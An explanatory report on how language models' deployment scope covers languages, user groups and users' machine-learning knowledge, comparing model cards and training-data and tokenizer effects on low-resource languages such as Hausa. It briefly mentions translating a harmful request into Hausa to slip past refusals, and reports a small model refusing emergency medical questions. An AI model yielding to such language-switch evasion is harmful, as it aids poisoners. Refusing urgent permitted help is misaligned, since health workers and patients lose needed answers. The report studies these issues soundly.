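# Who a language model is built for: languages, user groups and knowledge of machine learning

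## What a deployment scope is

A large language model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a computer program that produces text after learning statistical patterns from a large collection of writing. Every model works better for some languages, people and tasks than for others. A model's deployment scope is the range of languages, users and purposes for which its developer designs, tests and offers it. The declared scope is the part the developer states in a document, and any use beyond it is out-of-scope use.

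The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, states that most experts agree current systems cannot perform as well in languages with much less digital presence as they do in English. It is harder to determine how large the gaps are, whom they affect and what developers do about them, and the answers depend on how a model is built.

### How developers make and release a model

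To build a language model, developers collect writing from across the internet, remove duplicates and some harmful material, and split the rest into tokens, short pieces that are often parts of words. They then pre-train the model, which takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialized chips. The model repeatedly predicts the next token in a passage, and an algorithm adjusts its weights (the internal numbers that determine its output) to improve the predictions. The model learns grammar and facts from the text, without anyone programming them in, so it learns little of a language that has few passages in the collection.

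Pre-training produces a base model, which continues a text but does not reliably answer questions. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by training it on examples of good answers, rewarding outputs that people prefer and penalizing those they dislike. The same methods teach it to refuse harmful requests, such as one for help with a poisoning. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) describes the post-training data as overwhelmingly English and argues that the resulting safeguards weaken in other languages.

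A finished product usually contains more than a model. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that adds a chat window, web access and filters to several models, such as GPT-5. Both the model and the surrounding software can therefore limit the product's scope.

Developers release their work in three main forms:

- As downloadable weights, which anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter. The developer cannot recall them.
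- Through a programming interface, or API, by which other companies' software sends text to the model and receives an answer. An organization that builds a product this way is a deployer.
- As a consumer app, which asks no technical skill of its users.

*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model can be available without being accessible. The paper estimates that running the largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta offers for download, takes at least eight data-center chips, which cost about $200,000 in total. A rural clinic will not buy those chips, but it may run a much smaller model on a laptop or use an app when the connection holds. The small model and the app can give answers of very different quality.

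### Languages, user groups and machine learning familiarity

Scope has three dimensions besides purpose. The first is language, which involves more than vocabulary and grammar, because a model can write decent Hausa without knowing what a Hausa speaker wants to know. In *NaijaFacts*, Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) asked eight models 100 questions about Nigeria's official statistics in English and four Nigerian languages, then asked matching questions about the United Kingdom and the United States. GPT-5.6 got 28% of the Nigerian questions right in English and 29% in Hausa, and Claude Opus 5 got 28% and 21%. In English, the three strongest models scored between 66% and 79% on the British and American questions. For those models, most of the shortfall came from missing facts about Nigeria, so switching to English would not have helped much. The test covers a narrow kind of fact (81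 of the Nigerian answers come from a single survey report), and the best model did far better on African culture and politics.

A language counts as supported when the developer says that the model handles it. The developer may have tested this carefully or may have very little evidence for it.

The second dimension is the user group, meaning who the audience is and how large it is. Developers often name intended users, and they may restrict access by age or country. The size of the audience limits what a developer can assume about it. A hospital that gives an assistant to 200 nurses can train them and hear about mistakes. The maker of a free app with hundreds of millions of users can do neither, and cannot assume that those users share a profession or legal system, or that they can all reach a doctor.

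The third dimension, machine learning familiarity, is how well a user understands how models are made, what they can do and how they fail. It is distinct from education. A surgeon may not know that a model can state a wrong dose as confidently as a right one, while a teenager who has experimented with small models may know this well. People who lack this knowledge are at risk of over-reliance, which means accepting wrong outputs.

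Purpose varies independently of all three, which makes scope hard to test. For example, 40 languages, five user groups and 20 purposes give 4,000 combinations, and no developer tests them all. The usual shortcut is to test languages on general questions and medical skill in English, but the two results together may not predict medical skill in other languages. Gabriel and colleagues tested two small models with extra medical training. Both did respectably in English, but in Hausa they did no better than general models of similar size, and often worse.

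### Ability, testing, declaration and use

People often conflate four things when they discuss scope: what a model can do, what someone has tested, what the developer declares, and who actually uses it.

The languages listed for a model are weak evidence of its ability, since a list reflects what the developer chose to check or vouch for. Solaiman and colleagues compiled the lists for four leading models of early 2025. Llama 3.1 had eight languages and DeepSeek v3 about 70, and none of the four lists included Hausa. In an experiment by Gabriel and colleagues, however, a newer Gemini model answered medical questions in Hausa nearly as well as in English.

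A developer can also declare support for languages for which it has published no test results. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a page for customers, gives scores for a set of languages and adds that Claude is "capable in many languages beyond those benchmarked". It advises customers to test the languages they need. This is sensible advice for a company with engineers and native speakers on staff, but a person using Claude on a phone is unlikely to see it.

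Even a good score leaves some doubt about a model's ability, because results on tests before release do not reliably predict how a system performs in real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this an "evaluation gap". Sometimes the developer has not declared a scope at all, and then nobody can say exactly where out-of-scope use begins. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) note in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* that many models come with little or no documentation.

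### Misuse and good-faith use outside the scope

In an invented case, a health worker with no technical training at a small clinic in northern Nigeria uses a free assistant on a phone. Its developer tested it in English and describes it as a general aid for adults, without mentioning Hausa or clinical work. The worker types a message in Hausa asking whether a tuberculosis patient who feels well after two months of tablets can stop taking them.

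The answer is no. The standard course lasts six months, and stopping early is a main cause of drug-resistant tuberculosis.

A deployment scope includes the language people use. Gabriel and colleagues asked six models this question and 11 others on malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis, in matched English and Hausa versions. Two fluent Hausa speakers scored the 128 responses against Nigerian treatment guidelines, from 2 for a correct answer to −1 for a harmful one. Five small models that run without an internet connection averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa. The sixth, a large Gemini model, averaged 2.00 and 1.75. The study is small, neither scorer had clinical training, and some of the small models date from 2024. The second scorer put the small models slightly above zero in Hausa, at 0.18, but both scorers found a wide gap between the small models and the large one. Gabriel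 and colleagues conclude that safety claims based on English tests are "not false so much as inapplicable".

A larger project in Rwanda had more encouraging results. Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, gathered 5,609 clinical questions from 101 community health workers. According to a summary by CHW Central (2026), a resource site on such workers, the AI answers were generally better than those of local clinicians, and their quality dropped only slightly in the local language. So the worker's risk depends heavily on which model the app uses, and the worker probably does not know which one that is.

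The user group adds a different problem. A developer who pictures an adult asking about their own health may consider "talk to your doctor" a safe reply. Here the person asking is the closest thing the patient has to a doctor, and the patient will bear the consequences of the reply.

The third dimension is familiarity with machine learning. Nothing in the worker's training suggests that a fluent answer in Hausa can be wrong, or that asking again in English might be a useful check. The three dimensions compound, and a bilingual physician who knew how such models fail could receive the same bad reply and do no harm with it.

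The worker is using the model out of scope but in good faith. Misuse is use meant to cause harm or break the rules, as when someone translates a request for a poison into Hausa in the hope of avoiding a refusal. Both people encounter the same weakness, thin training in Hausa, but the two cases call for opposite responses from the model. More refusals would hinder the poisoner, but they would also leave the clinic without an answer, which is dangerous in an emergency. One of the small models in the Hausa experiment tended to refuse, and the study counted such refusals as harmful when the question described an emergency.

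The field does not use "misuse" consistently. Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template*, a form from the company that hosts many downloadable models, asks developers how their model may be "misused (used in a way it will not work for)". By that wording, the clinic worker is misusing the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates malicious use from malfunctions, which is closer to the distinction here. Some cases are hard to classify under any definition. If the app's terms forbid medical use and the worker knows it, asking anyway is misuse, even with a kind motive, because it breaks a rule on purpose. If the worker never saw the terms, it is not misuse. The two cases differ in what the worker knew and intended, so a developer could not tell them apart from the questions, which are identical.

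### Six classes of language resources

Hausa is not a small language. Adelani (2025), in *Natural language processing for African languages*, gives it 51 million first-language speakers and 77 million in all. Yet its Wikipedia held 36.7 megabytes of text when Adelani compiled the figures, against 19,000 for English. Researchers call such a language low-resource: it has little digital text or labeled data, however many people speak it. (Labeled data means examples that people have marked up for a task, such as sentences paired with translations.)

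The most common way to grade languages on this scale comes from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020). The paper plots 2,485 languages by the number of labeled datasets in two large catalogs and the number of Wikipedia pages, then divides them into six classes.

| Class | Name | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Left-Behinds | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
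| 1 | The Scraping-Bys | Cherokee, Bhojpuri | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | The Hopefuls | Zulu, Irish | 19 | 300 million |
| 3 | The Rising Stars | Indonesian, Hebrew | 28 | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | The Underdogs | Russian, Korean | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | The Winners | English, Spanish | 7 | 2.5 billion |

Class 0 languages have almost no digital text, labeled or unlabeled. Hausa is in class 2. Class 3 languages have a strong web presence but few labeled datasets. Class 4 languages have nearly as much unlabeled text as the top class but less labeled data. About 98% of the languages are in classes 0 to 2, and together they have about 2.3 billion speakers.

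A language's number of speakers is a poor guide to its class. Joshi and colleagues report that Dutch had 29 million native speakers and two million Wikipedia articles, while Somali had 18 million speakers and only 5,500 articles.

The classes are becoming outdated. Wikipedia was a reasonable proxy for available text in 2020, but developers now train on text from the whole web. Adelani regraded African languages by their share of a large web archive, which moved Somali from class 1 to 3 and Swahili from 2 to 3, and left Hausa unchanged. In *BYOL*, Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism and propose four tiers based on the number of words of usable web text, with boundaries at 5 million, 2 billion and 100 billion words.

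Researchers also disagree about which languages count as "low-resource". *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) applies the term to classes 0 to 3, but notes that several studies also use it for Basque, which is in class 4. Two papers that report results for low-resource languages may therefore cover very different languages.

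### What kinds of evidence exist

Developers' documents show what a company declares, such as whether Hausa is among the supported languages and perhaps which test led to its inclusion, but they provide little evidence of how the model performs at a clinic. Measurements of training text help explain why a model is weak in a language, and can reveal likely problems before anyone runs a test. Many developers disclose little about their data, however, so researchers often have to work from public web archives instead.

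Tests of ability and safety come closest to a direct comparison between languages, because the questions stay the same while the language changes. But scores depend heavily on the choice of questions, so a score on one topic alone can mislead. In an English-only extension of *NaijaFacts* to all 54 African countries, Afolabi and colleagues found that their best model scored 96% on culture and 26% on statistics.

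A test also can't show what people do with a model's answers, so researchers need experiments with users. *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* (Abaluck et al., 2025) is a registered trial at two Nigerian clinics in which health workers drafted a care plan for each patient, received comments from a model and could then revise the plan. They liked the advice and changed their prescribing for more than half of the patients. Academic physicians who later read a subset of the notes preferred the revised plans. But the physicians on site, who examined the same patients and did not know which plan was which, saw little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment.

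Usage records and surveys show who is asking, in which languages and for what, but rarely whether the reply was right. Case reports connect a particular reply to a particular harm, and one good case proves that a failure can happen. They can't be used to estimate how often it happens, because if the tuberculosis patient in the example stops the tablets and falls ill again months later, probably nobody will trace the illness to a question typed into a phone.

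## What developers' documents say about languages and intended users

When developers declare a language model's scope, they usually do so in a model card, a structured document that describes the model, its purpose and how they tested it. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019 in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. Its intended use section covers primary uses, primary users and out-of-scope uses. The format was designed for machine learning models in general, many of which never handle text, so this section has no separate entry for language.

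The template that Hugging Face now offers has a field for language, but a developer can enter "Hausa" without stating how well the model writes Hausa or how anyone checked. Hugging Face also wants a "sociotechnic", such as a lawyer, ethicist or sociologist, to help the people who built the model work out which uses are out of scope. A small team probably has no such person. Hugging Face would like test results broken down by subgroup and type of task, but concedes that developers mostly use that part of the card for overall scores.

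Four researchers at the company, including Mitchell, argued in *Stronger Together* (Pistilli, Jernite and colleagues, 2023) that model cards had become "a kind of norm". In their view, a developer who expects to report results for different social groups has a reason to build a model that works equally well for all of them. The incentive works only if developers publish such results, and they often don't publish results for different languages.

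### From specialists to everyone

The early model cards addressed specialists. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, could continue a passage of English but was not trained as an assistant. In the card extracts on *GPT-2 Medium*, a Hugging Face page, OpenAI names "AI researchers and practitioners" as the primary intended users and says it does not support uses that require the text to be true. It could imagine people using the model for grammar help, fiction or amusing chatbots. But it recommended against building GPT-2 into a system that interacts with people unless the developer first studied the relevant biases, which assumes a developer able to run such a study. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* describes publishing a model card as part of the company's approach to bias.

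Three years later the audience was much broader. BigScience's *BLOOM LM* (2022) is the card for an open model trained on 45 natural languages. A research collaboration trained the model to "enable public research", with money from the French government and Hugging Face. The card's list of direct users nevertheless starts with the general public, followed by researchers, students and educators. The card also has a category for people who don't use the model but are affected by decisions based on its output, as the patient would be in the tuberculosis example.

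BigScience combined this wide audience with very narrow uses. It ruled out biomedical, legal, political and financial settings, as well as generating factual content or reliable summaries. A member of the public who followed these rules could do little more than produce text and examine it. No language is out of scope, although the card gives the training shares of 33 African and South Asian languages, down to 0.00002% for Chitumbuka, a language of Malawi and Zambia. BigScience did not describe Chitumbuka as supported. Publishing the number without interpreting it is honest, but readers need some knowledge of how models learn to draw their own conclusions.

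The card is also clearer about misuse than some later documents. BigScience used the word only for intentional harm and listed out-of-scope uses separately, whereas the current Hugging Face template distinguishes the two less clearly.

In April 2025, Meta wrote in *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E*, the card for a family of downloadable models, that its AI "is meant to serve everyone". This goal was more realistic than it would have been for GPT-2, because one version of Llama 4 is trained for assistant-like chat. But the card lists only 12 supported languages, and a large share of people speak none of them.

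### Five scope statements compared

The newest such statement is in the Jais Team's *Jais 3* (2026), a November report on six downloadable models for Arabic speakers. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page, by contrast, covers Claude, a closed model that customers can use but not download.

| Developer and model | Languages named | Other languages | Users named |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-2 | English | No statement | AI researchers and practitioners |
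| BigScience, BLOOM | 45 languages in the training text | No statement | General public, researchers, students, educators and others |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 12 supported languages | Out of scope, but developers may adapt the model and take responsibility | "Everyone" |
| Anthropic, Claude | Those with published scores | "Capable in many", without names | None; the page addresses customers |
| Jais Team, Jais 3 | Arabic and English | Out of scope where an application depends on reliable performance | None |

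The Jais Team excludes applications that "depend on reliable performance in languages other than Arabic or English". That would cover a tax helpline in French, but probably not an idle conversation in French. Meta's exclusion is broader and covers any use, however casual, in languages "beyond those explicitly referenced as supported".

A note under Meta's clause partly relaxes it. Meta pre-trained Llama 4 on text in 200 languages, and developers may fine-tune it (train it further on examples of their own) for languages beyond the 12, but they are then "responsible for ensuring" that the use is safe. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* also allows this if developers follow the license and the acceptable use policy. The note doesn't explicitly permit developers to offer the model in Hausa, for example, without fine-tuning it first, which would be cheaper. By the wording of the main clause, that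 use remains out of scope. The note on responsibility was still in the card in July 2026, when the monitoring service ConductAtlas captured it for its *Out-of-Scope Language and Image Use*.

### What "supported" means

Meta does not define "supported" in the card. In its announcement of the release, Hugging Face says the training data covers 200 languages, "with specific fine-tuning support for 12". The "supported" languages are therefore most likely the ones Meta used in post-training. If so, the list matters in practice, because a model can learn much of a language in pre-training and still handle instructions or refusals badly in it.

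Support for a language does not always extend to every feature. According to Meta's guide for developers, *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, Llama 4 understands images in English only. Although the model supports Vietnamese, a user who asks in Vietnamese about a photo of a medicine label is therefore using it outside its declared scope.

Meta publishes little evidence for its list of 12 languages. The model card reports two multilingual tests, each as a single average, so a reader cannot tell how well the model does in Tagalog or Hindi. The only language other than English with its own scores is Kalamang, which is not on the list and is spoken by a small community in Indonesian New Guinea. Meta includes it to show that the model can translate using a long book supplied in the prompt.

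Others read more into the list than it contains. ConductAtlas interprets the card to mean that Meta's safety evaluations cover the 12 languages. Meta may well have tested them all, but it doesn't name the languages when it mentions multilingual safety work in the card. Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, an entry in the company's model catalog, lists the same 12 under "key model capabilities", although Meta wrote the list partly as a limit.

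Meta's guide for developers also contains a suggested system prompt, the standing instructions that a deployer gives to a model. The prompt lists the model's 12 languages and includes an instruction to reply in whatever language the user writes, but none to warn users whose language is not on the list. A deployer who copied the prompt unchanged could easily end up with an assistant that answers Hausa in Hausa without indicating that the language is out of scope.

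Language names are also broad. "Arabic" is one entry on Meta's list, but the Jais Team explains that it covers a written standard and several regional dialects, which people increasingly also type in Latin letters. The team aims to cover the standard and the major dialects, and publishes separate results for many of these tasks. It also tested its models for harmful answers in both Arabic and English, so it has published far more evidence for its short list of languages than Meta has for its longer one.

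Even here, the tests do not completely match the purpose. The Jais Team built the models "to complete tasks for Arabic speakers" and presents them as agents, meaning that they can plan a task in several steps and carry it out with software tools. Nine of the eleven tests of these abilities are in English. One of the two Arabic tests, a set of 220 office tasks such as turning a government notice into a spreadsheet, is not yet public. The team did not run the smallest model on any of the eleven tests because it intends that model for devices such as phones.

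### What the documents assume about users

Of the five documents, only OpenAI's model card for GPT-2 restricts the intended users to people with technical knowledge. BigScience sorts users by role and lists the public first. Neither Meta nor the Jais Team states what a user should understand about machine learning before relying on a model's answer.

Meta and the Jais Team expect a lot of developers. Meta warns that nobody can predict the model's outputs and tells developers to run safety tests for their own application. The Jais Team asks them to evaluate the model for their use case and add safeguards. This advice, like Anthropic's advice to test the languages one needs, suits companies better than individuals. But the Jais report also links to a web version of the model, whose users are unlikely to evaluate it first.

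The clauses on high-stakes decisions have a similar weakness. BigScience placed biomedical use out of scope, but the Jais Team only excludes relying on the model for medical decisions "without appropriate human oversight". If the clinic in the earlier example were in rural Egypt, the health worker might ask about the tuberculosis tablets in Arabic, read the reply and then decide what to tell the patient. That could pass for human oversight, even though the worker may not know that a fluent answer can be wrong. An "appropriate" overseer presumably has to know this, but the report doesn't define the word.

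The documents are also hard for lay readers to understand. Results in Meta's card have labels such as "macro_avg/acc_char", and the GPT-2 page reports perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. BigScience made the most visible effort to help. Several parts of its card open with a note on whom they are for, and a glossary explains perplexity and "high-stakes settings". The glossary is optional in the Hugging Face template. Even a lay reader who understood all the vocabulary in Meta's card would find little to act on, because the instructions are for developers.

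### An audit of 23 releases

These five documents are not a representative sample. A wider check comes from Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, a study that mainly concerns the quality of multilingual tests. The researchers also read the technical reports, model cards and blog posts for 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026, of which 15 had downloadable weights and eight were closed. They gave each release one point for every "yes" to five questions:

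- Does the developer disclose the mix of languages in the training text?
- Does it report any multilingual test?
- Does it list the languages it tested?
- Does it name a method for detecting contamination, which occurs when test questions leak into the training text and inflate the score?
- Does it report the results of that check?

The releases averaged 1.87 out of 5. Open releases averaged 2.47, and the eight closed ones averaged 0.75. Of the open releases, 60% disclosed the mix of languages in the training text and 73% listed the languages tested. None of the closed releases disclosed the mix, and one listed the languages tested. Only three releases, all open, reported any check for contamination, and they used methods designed for English tests.

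Developers reported no multilingual tests for eight of the 23 releases. Uppadhyay and colleagues name GPT, Grok, Mistral 3, BharatGen, Command-R+, OLMo and Kimi K2.5 among the releases with little multilingual evidence. Kimi's developers call it "very English centric". The evidence for Sarvam, which was trained on 22 Indian languages, appears to come mostly from a new test that its developers created and another language model judged. By contrast, the Aya family's developers reported tests in 23 to 70 languages, depending on the model. Safety results in several languages were even rarer and came with only four releases (Tiny Aya, Command A, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6).

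The score is a crude measure. A developer earns the same point for testing two languages as for testing 70, and two of the five points concern contamination, so a complete account of languages alone cannot earn more than three. Developers get no credit for naming intended users or declaring a language out of scope, which Meta and the Jais Team do best. The audit also left out customer help pages, where Anthropic publishes its scores by language. With only eight closed releases, one more good report would have moved the closed percentages by more than 12 percentage points. But the difference between open and closed releases is too large for any of these limitations to explain.

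Llama 4's model card runs to many pages, but Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, which assesses the company's disclosures item by item, notes that Meta does not identify the specific public datasets it used. Without knowing the datasets, outsiders cannot work out how much Tagalog or Hausa was in the training data.

### Whether providers publish official language lists

At least one major provider publishes an official list of languages, although someone who looked mainly at closed products could conclude that none does. Meta names 12 languages for Llama 4, and its FAQ uses the words "officially supported" and gives a figure of eight for several earlier Llama models. The Jais Team, a much smaller provider, names two. Solaiman and colleagues compiled lists for four leading models in early 2025.

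Developers of closed models rarely publish a complete list of supported languages with evidence for each. Anthropic's page, for example, does not show the limits of Claude's language ability. In the audit, seven of the eight closed releases did not even list the languages they were tested in.

Some developers of open models advertise how many languages their models support. The Jais Team reports that Google claims more than 140 languages for Gemma 3 and that Alibaba's Qwen family went from 119 languages and dialects to 201 within two versions. A large count is useful marketing but weak evidence of quality. On one multilingual exam that the team cites, a Gemma 3 model scored 7.8 percentage points lower in Arabic than in English, and a Qwen3 model 6.9 points lower. Arabic has hundreds of millions of speakers and a good deal of text online, so languages with fewer speakers and less text are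 unlikely to do better.

### Intent, responsibility and readership

The documents are good evidence of what developers intended. If a company builds a Hausa health app on Llama 4 and the app gives dangerous advice, the model card shows that Meta did not offer the model for Hausa and that it expected the company to make sure the app was safe. The law might divide the responsibility differently.

Scope statements are much weaker evidence of how well a model works, since a language missing from the list may simply be untested. Including a language is a little more informative, because the developer is publicly claiming to support it, but Meta's averages show how little evidence there may be for each listed language. A scope statement is best used as a reason to look for test results, and as a warning where there are none.

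A document also cannot show whether anyone has read it. Hugging Face displays monthly download counts for models, recently about 510,000 for GPT-2 Medium and 11,000 for Llama 4 Scout, but the same pages offer a few lines of code that download the model automatically, so people can download it without reading the documentation. People who use a product built on the model are even less likely to see the scope statement. The Llama 4 license requires a company that offers such a product to display the words "Built with Llama", but not the list of languages.

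Meta states that it cannot see what people type into downloaded copies of its models unless they publish it or send it to the company. Meta therefore has no direct way of knowing how often people use Llama 4 in the languages that its model card puts out of scope.

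## How training text and tokenization decide which languages work

A scope statement records what a developer will vouch for, but a model's ability in a language depends largely on its training text, much of which comes from the web. Before a web page in Hausa can improve a model's Hausa, a crawler has to find the page, software has to recognize the language, and filters have to let the page through. The developer then decides how much Hausa to include, and a tokenizer splits the text into the tokens the model learns from. A problem at any of these steps can make the model worse at Hausa.

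### Web text and numbers of speakers

English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses, according to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (August 2026). Languages spoken mainly in poorer countries are underrepresented online, even those with hundreds of millions of speakers.

Common Crawl, a foundation that copies billions of web pages and publishes the copies, provides more detailed figures. Many developers build their training collections from its pages. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of models in 30 languages, lists each language's share of a March 2026 crawl alongside its number of speakers. The table shows 11 of the 30 languages.

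| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of pages |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1,500+ | 41.06% |
| German | 135 | 5.98% |
| Polish | 40 | 2.04% |
| Czech | 10 | 1.15% |
| Indonesian | 200 | 1.10% |
| Arabic | 370 | 0.65% |
| Tamil | 85 | 0.049% |
| Icelandic | 0.37 | 0.038% |
| Tagalog | 80 | 0.010% |
| Kinyarwanda | 13 | 0.003% |
| Fijian | 0.35 | 0.0001% |

Per speaker, Icelandic has nearly 180 times as many web pages as Tamil. Income explains only part of such differences. Tagalog has few pages for its 80 million speakers because the Philippine web is mostly in English. Common Crawl's October 2026 crawl holds 2.16 billion pages, and if Fijian's share is the same as in March, only about 2,000 of them are in Fijian.

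These counts are uncertain. Thom Vaughan, an engineer at the foundation, writes that its language detector can identify 160 languages, so it cannot count pages in any other language. Burkert and colleagues add that the detector probably undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts, such as Khmer and Tigrinya.

The share of English also depends on what one counts. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi, 2026) reports that in July 2026 English accounted for 40.6% of Common Crawl's pages and, according to a separate survey, 49.6% of websites. OBDILCI's *MECILDI V1 FIRST RUN ON TRANCO SERIES* (2026), which allows for sites that publish in several languages, puts English at 22% of pages on a million of the most visited sites. Common Crawl's figure is the most useful of these for predicting what a model has learned, because models are trained on its pages.

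Plenty of raw text does not guarantee a good assistant. Mortazavi and colleagues describe a Persian collection of 72.9 billion tokens but find that Persian is short of preference data, the judgments about better and worse answers that developers use in post-training.

### From web pages to a training mix

Filters are supposed to remove menus, spam and other junk, but rules designed for English can remove good text in other languages. *Jais 3* describes several such cases. One rule treated a high proportion of capital letters as a sign of junk. Arabic has no capitals, so the only ones the software could count were in acronyms such as CNN, and the rule removed 22.4% of an Arabic news source. Another rule, based on the proportion of alphabetic characters, rejected 54.4% of a set of high-quality Arabic texts. After the Jais team relaxed the rule, it rejected 9.6%.

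The text that survives may come from a narrow range of sources. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) traced the origin of pages in FineWeb-2, a large collection of non-English web text. State media supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages and 8.3% of the Turkmen pages, compared with 1.0% of the Russian and 0.2% of the Chinese.

Some developers disclose the final mix of languages in their training data. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) note in *ATLAS* that only 8% of the training tokens for Meta's Llama 3 were not English. The figure is about 7% for K2 Horizon, the open model family on which the Jais Team built its own models. That 7% covers 17 languages, of which Arabic is the second largest. About 59% of Common Crawl's pages are in languages other than English, so the non-English share of both developers' training data is far smaller than that of Common Crawl. This is partly because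 the training data includes other kinds of material. K2 Horizon's 22 trillion tokens include code, mathematics and about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text.

### How developers set each language's share

Developers who want a multilingual model rarely copy the proportions of the available text, because the smallest languages would almost disappear. A common method is to sample by the formula p_i ∝ n_i^α, where n_i is the amount of text in language i and p_i is that language's share of the training mix, scaled so that all shares add up to 100%. The developer chooses the exponent α. A value of 1 keeps the original proportions, 0 gives every language the same share, and values in between shift the mix towards small languages.

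Suppose a developer has 1,000 units of text in one language, 10 in a second and 1 in a third, and draws 1,000 units for training.

| α | Large language | Medium language | Small language | Passes over the small language's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% | About 1 |
| 0.3 | 72.6% | 18.2% | 9.1% | About 91 |
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | About 333 |

With an exponent of 0.3, the small language's share rises from 0.1% to 9.1%, but the developer has only one unit of its text and has to repeat it about 91 times. An exponent of 0.3 is realistic, since *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (Dag, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) used it to train models on up to 200 languages.

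Repeating the same text helps a model less each time. Longpre and colleagues model this by converting repeated text into an equivalent amount of new text. If a language has U unique tokens and the model trains on D tokens in total, the equivalent amount is U × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(D/U − 1)))/λ], where λ sets how quickly the benefit fades. With a λ of 0.1, chosen only for illustration, 91 passes over a text are worth about 11 times its length in new text, and further passes add almost nothing. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) also found diminishing returns, but models tolerated far more repetition of scarce text when it was mixed with plentiful text than when they trained on it alone. So 91 passes may still be worthwhile, though they can't replace the missing text.

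### Transfer between languages

A model can also improve in one language by training on another. To measure this, Longpre and colleagues trained models on equal amounts of two languages and counted the tokens each model needed to match one trained on the target language alone. If a model needed exactly twice as many, the second language had made no difference and the score was zero. The score was positive if the model needed fewer tokens and negative if it needed more. They measured 80 pairs this way and estimated scores for the remaining pairs among 38 languages.

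English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages. Close relatives such as Indonesian and Malay also helped each other. But the average score was −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that do not, so a typical partner did some harm. Urdu and Pashto did badly with every partner. The benefit was often one-sided. Across all pairs, knowing that one language helped another was almost no help in predicting the reverse.

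Sharing a script made more difference than belonging to the same language family. Longpre and colleagues think this is because languages with a common script can share tokens. Hausa is related to Arabic and Amharic but uses the Latin alphabet, as English does, so training on English text may well help it more.

### The cost of adding languages

When a model of fixed size is trained on more languages, its performance in each one tends to get worse. Researchers call this the curse of multilinguality. The usual explanation is that the languages share a limited number of weights.

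Longpre and colleagues ran 774 training experiments, with models of up to 8 billion weights, and estimated what a developer must do to avoid the loss. To serve four times as many languages equally well, the model needs to be 1.4 times as large and train on 2.74 times as many tokens in total, which takes about 3.8 times the computation. Each language needs about 32% less of its own text, which suggests that in a broad mix the languages help each other on balance, despite the negative averages for pairs.

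Most large models now use a design called mixture of experts, which reduces the problem. The model contains many blocks of weights, called experts, but uses only a few for any token, so it can store more without much more computation. Dag and colleagues expanded training from 12 languages to 200 and measured how much worse the models became at predicting text in the original 12. With 32 experts, the decline was 83% smaller than in a model without separate experts. When they repeated the comparison at one model size with different random starting points, the figure ranged from 66% to 84%.

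A model can perform well on average and still get worse in particular languages. In one comparison, Dag and colleagues went from 50 languages to 200 and found that restoring the average for the original 50 took 1.92 times the computation. The model was still worse than before in 32 of those 50. Doing at least as well in all 50 took 2.32 times the computation. These models were small, using at most 590 million weights per token in the main experiments, so the exact figures may not apply to commercial models.

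Researchers disagree about whether the curse is a real limit. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the space a model needs to represent its languages well has to grow only with the logarithm of their number. Going from 100 languages to 1,000 therefore requires the same increase in space as going from 10 to 100. The paper still observes the curse in actual models. *ÜberWeb* (2026) attributes many of the reported losses to poor text. In its experiments, improving only the English text raised test results in 12 of 13 other languages, with an average relative gain of 3.9%. That is encouraging for developers who can afford careful curation, but handling 13 languages is much easier than handling 200.

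Scarce training text also leaves signs inside the models. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers (a vector), and it needs different vectors to tell tokens apart. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (Meyer and Buys, 2026) examined nine open models in 30 languages. In the final layer, the less text a language had, the more its vectors tended to point in the same direction. This correlation was very strong in one Llama model (−0.95) and weak in the largest Gemma model (−0.25). Further training with a penalty for such clustering spread the vectors out, but it improved test results only slightly, and only in the larger models. The clustering is therefore probably more a symptom of scarce data than the main reason for poor performance.

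### Why tokenizers split some languages more finely

A tokenizer also depends on a sample of text. The most common way to build one is byte-pair encoding, which starts with a vocabulary of the 256 possible bytes, the small units in which computers store text. A program finds the pair of neighboring units that occurs most often in the sample, adds it to the vocabulary as a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. In an English sample, "t" and "h" soon merge into "th", then "th" and "e" into "the". Common English words end up as single tokens, while a Hausa word stays in pieces unless it is frequent in the sample.

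Some scripts have a further disadvantage. In UTF-8, the standard way of storing text, a plain Latin letter takes one byte, an Arabic or Cyrillic letter takes two, and a Bengali, Khmer or Amharic character takes three. A byte-level tokenizer therefore needs two merges to form one complete Bengali character.

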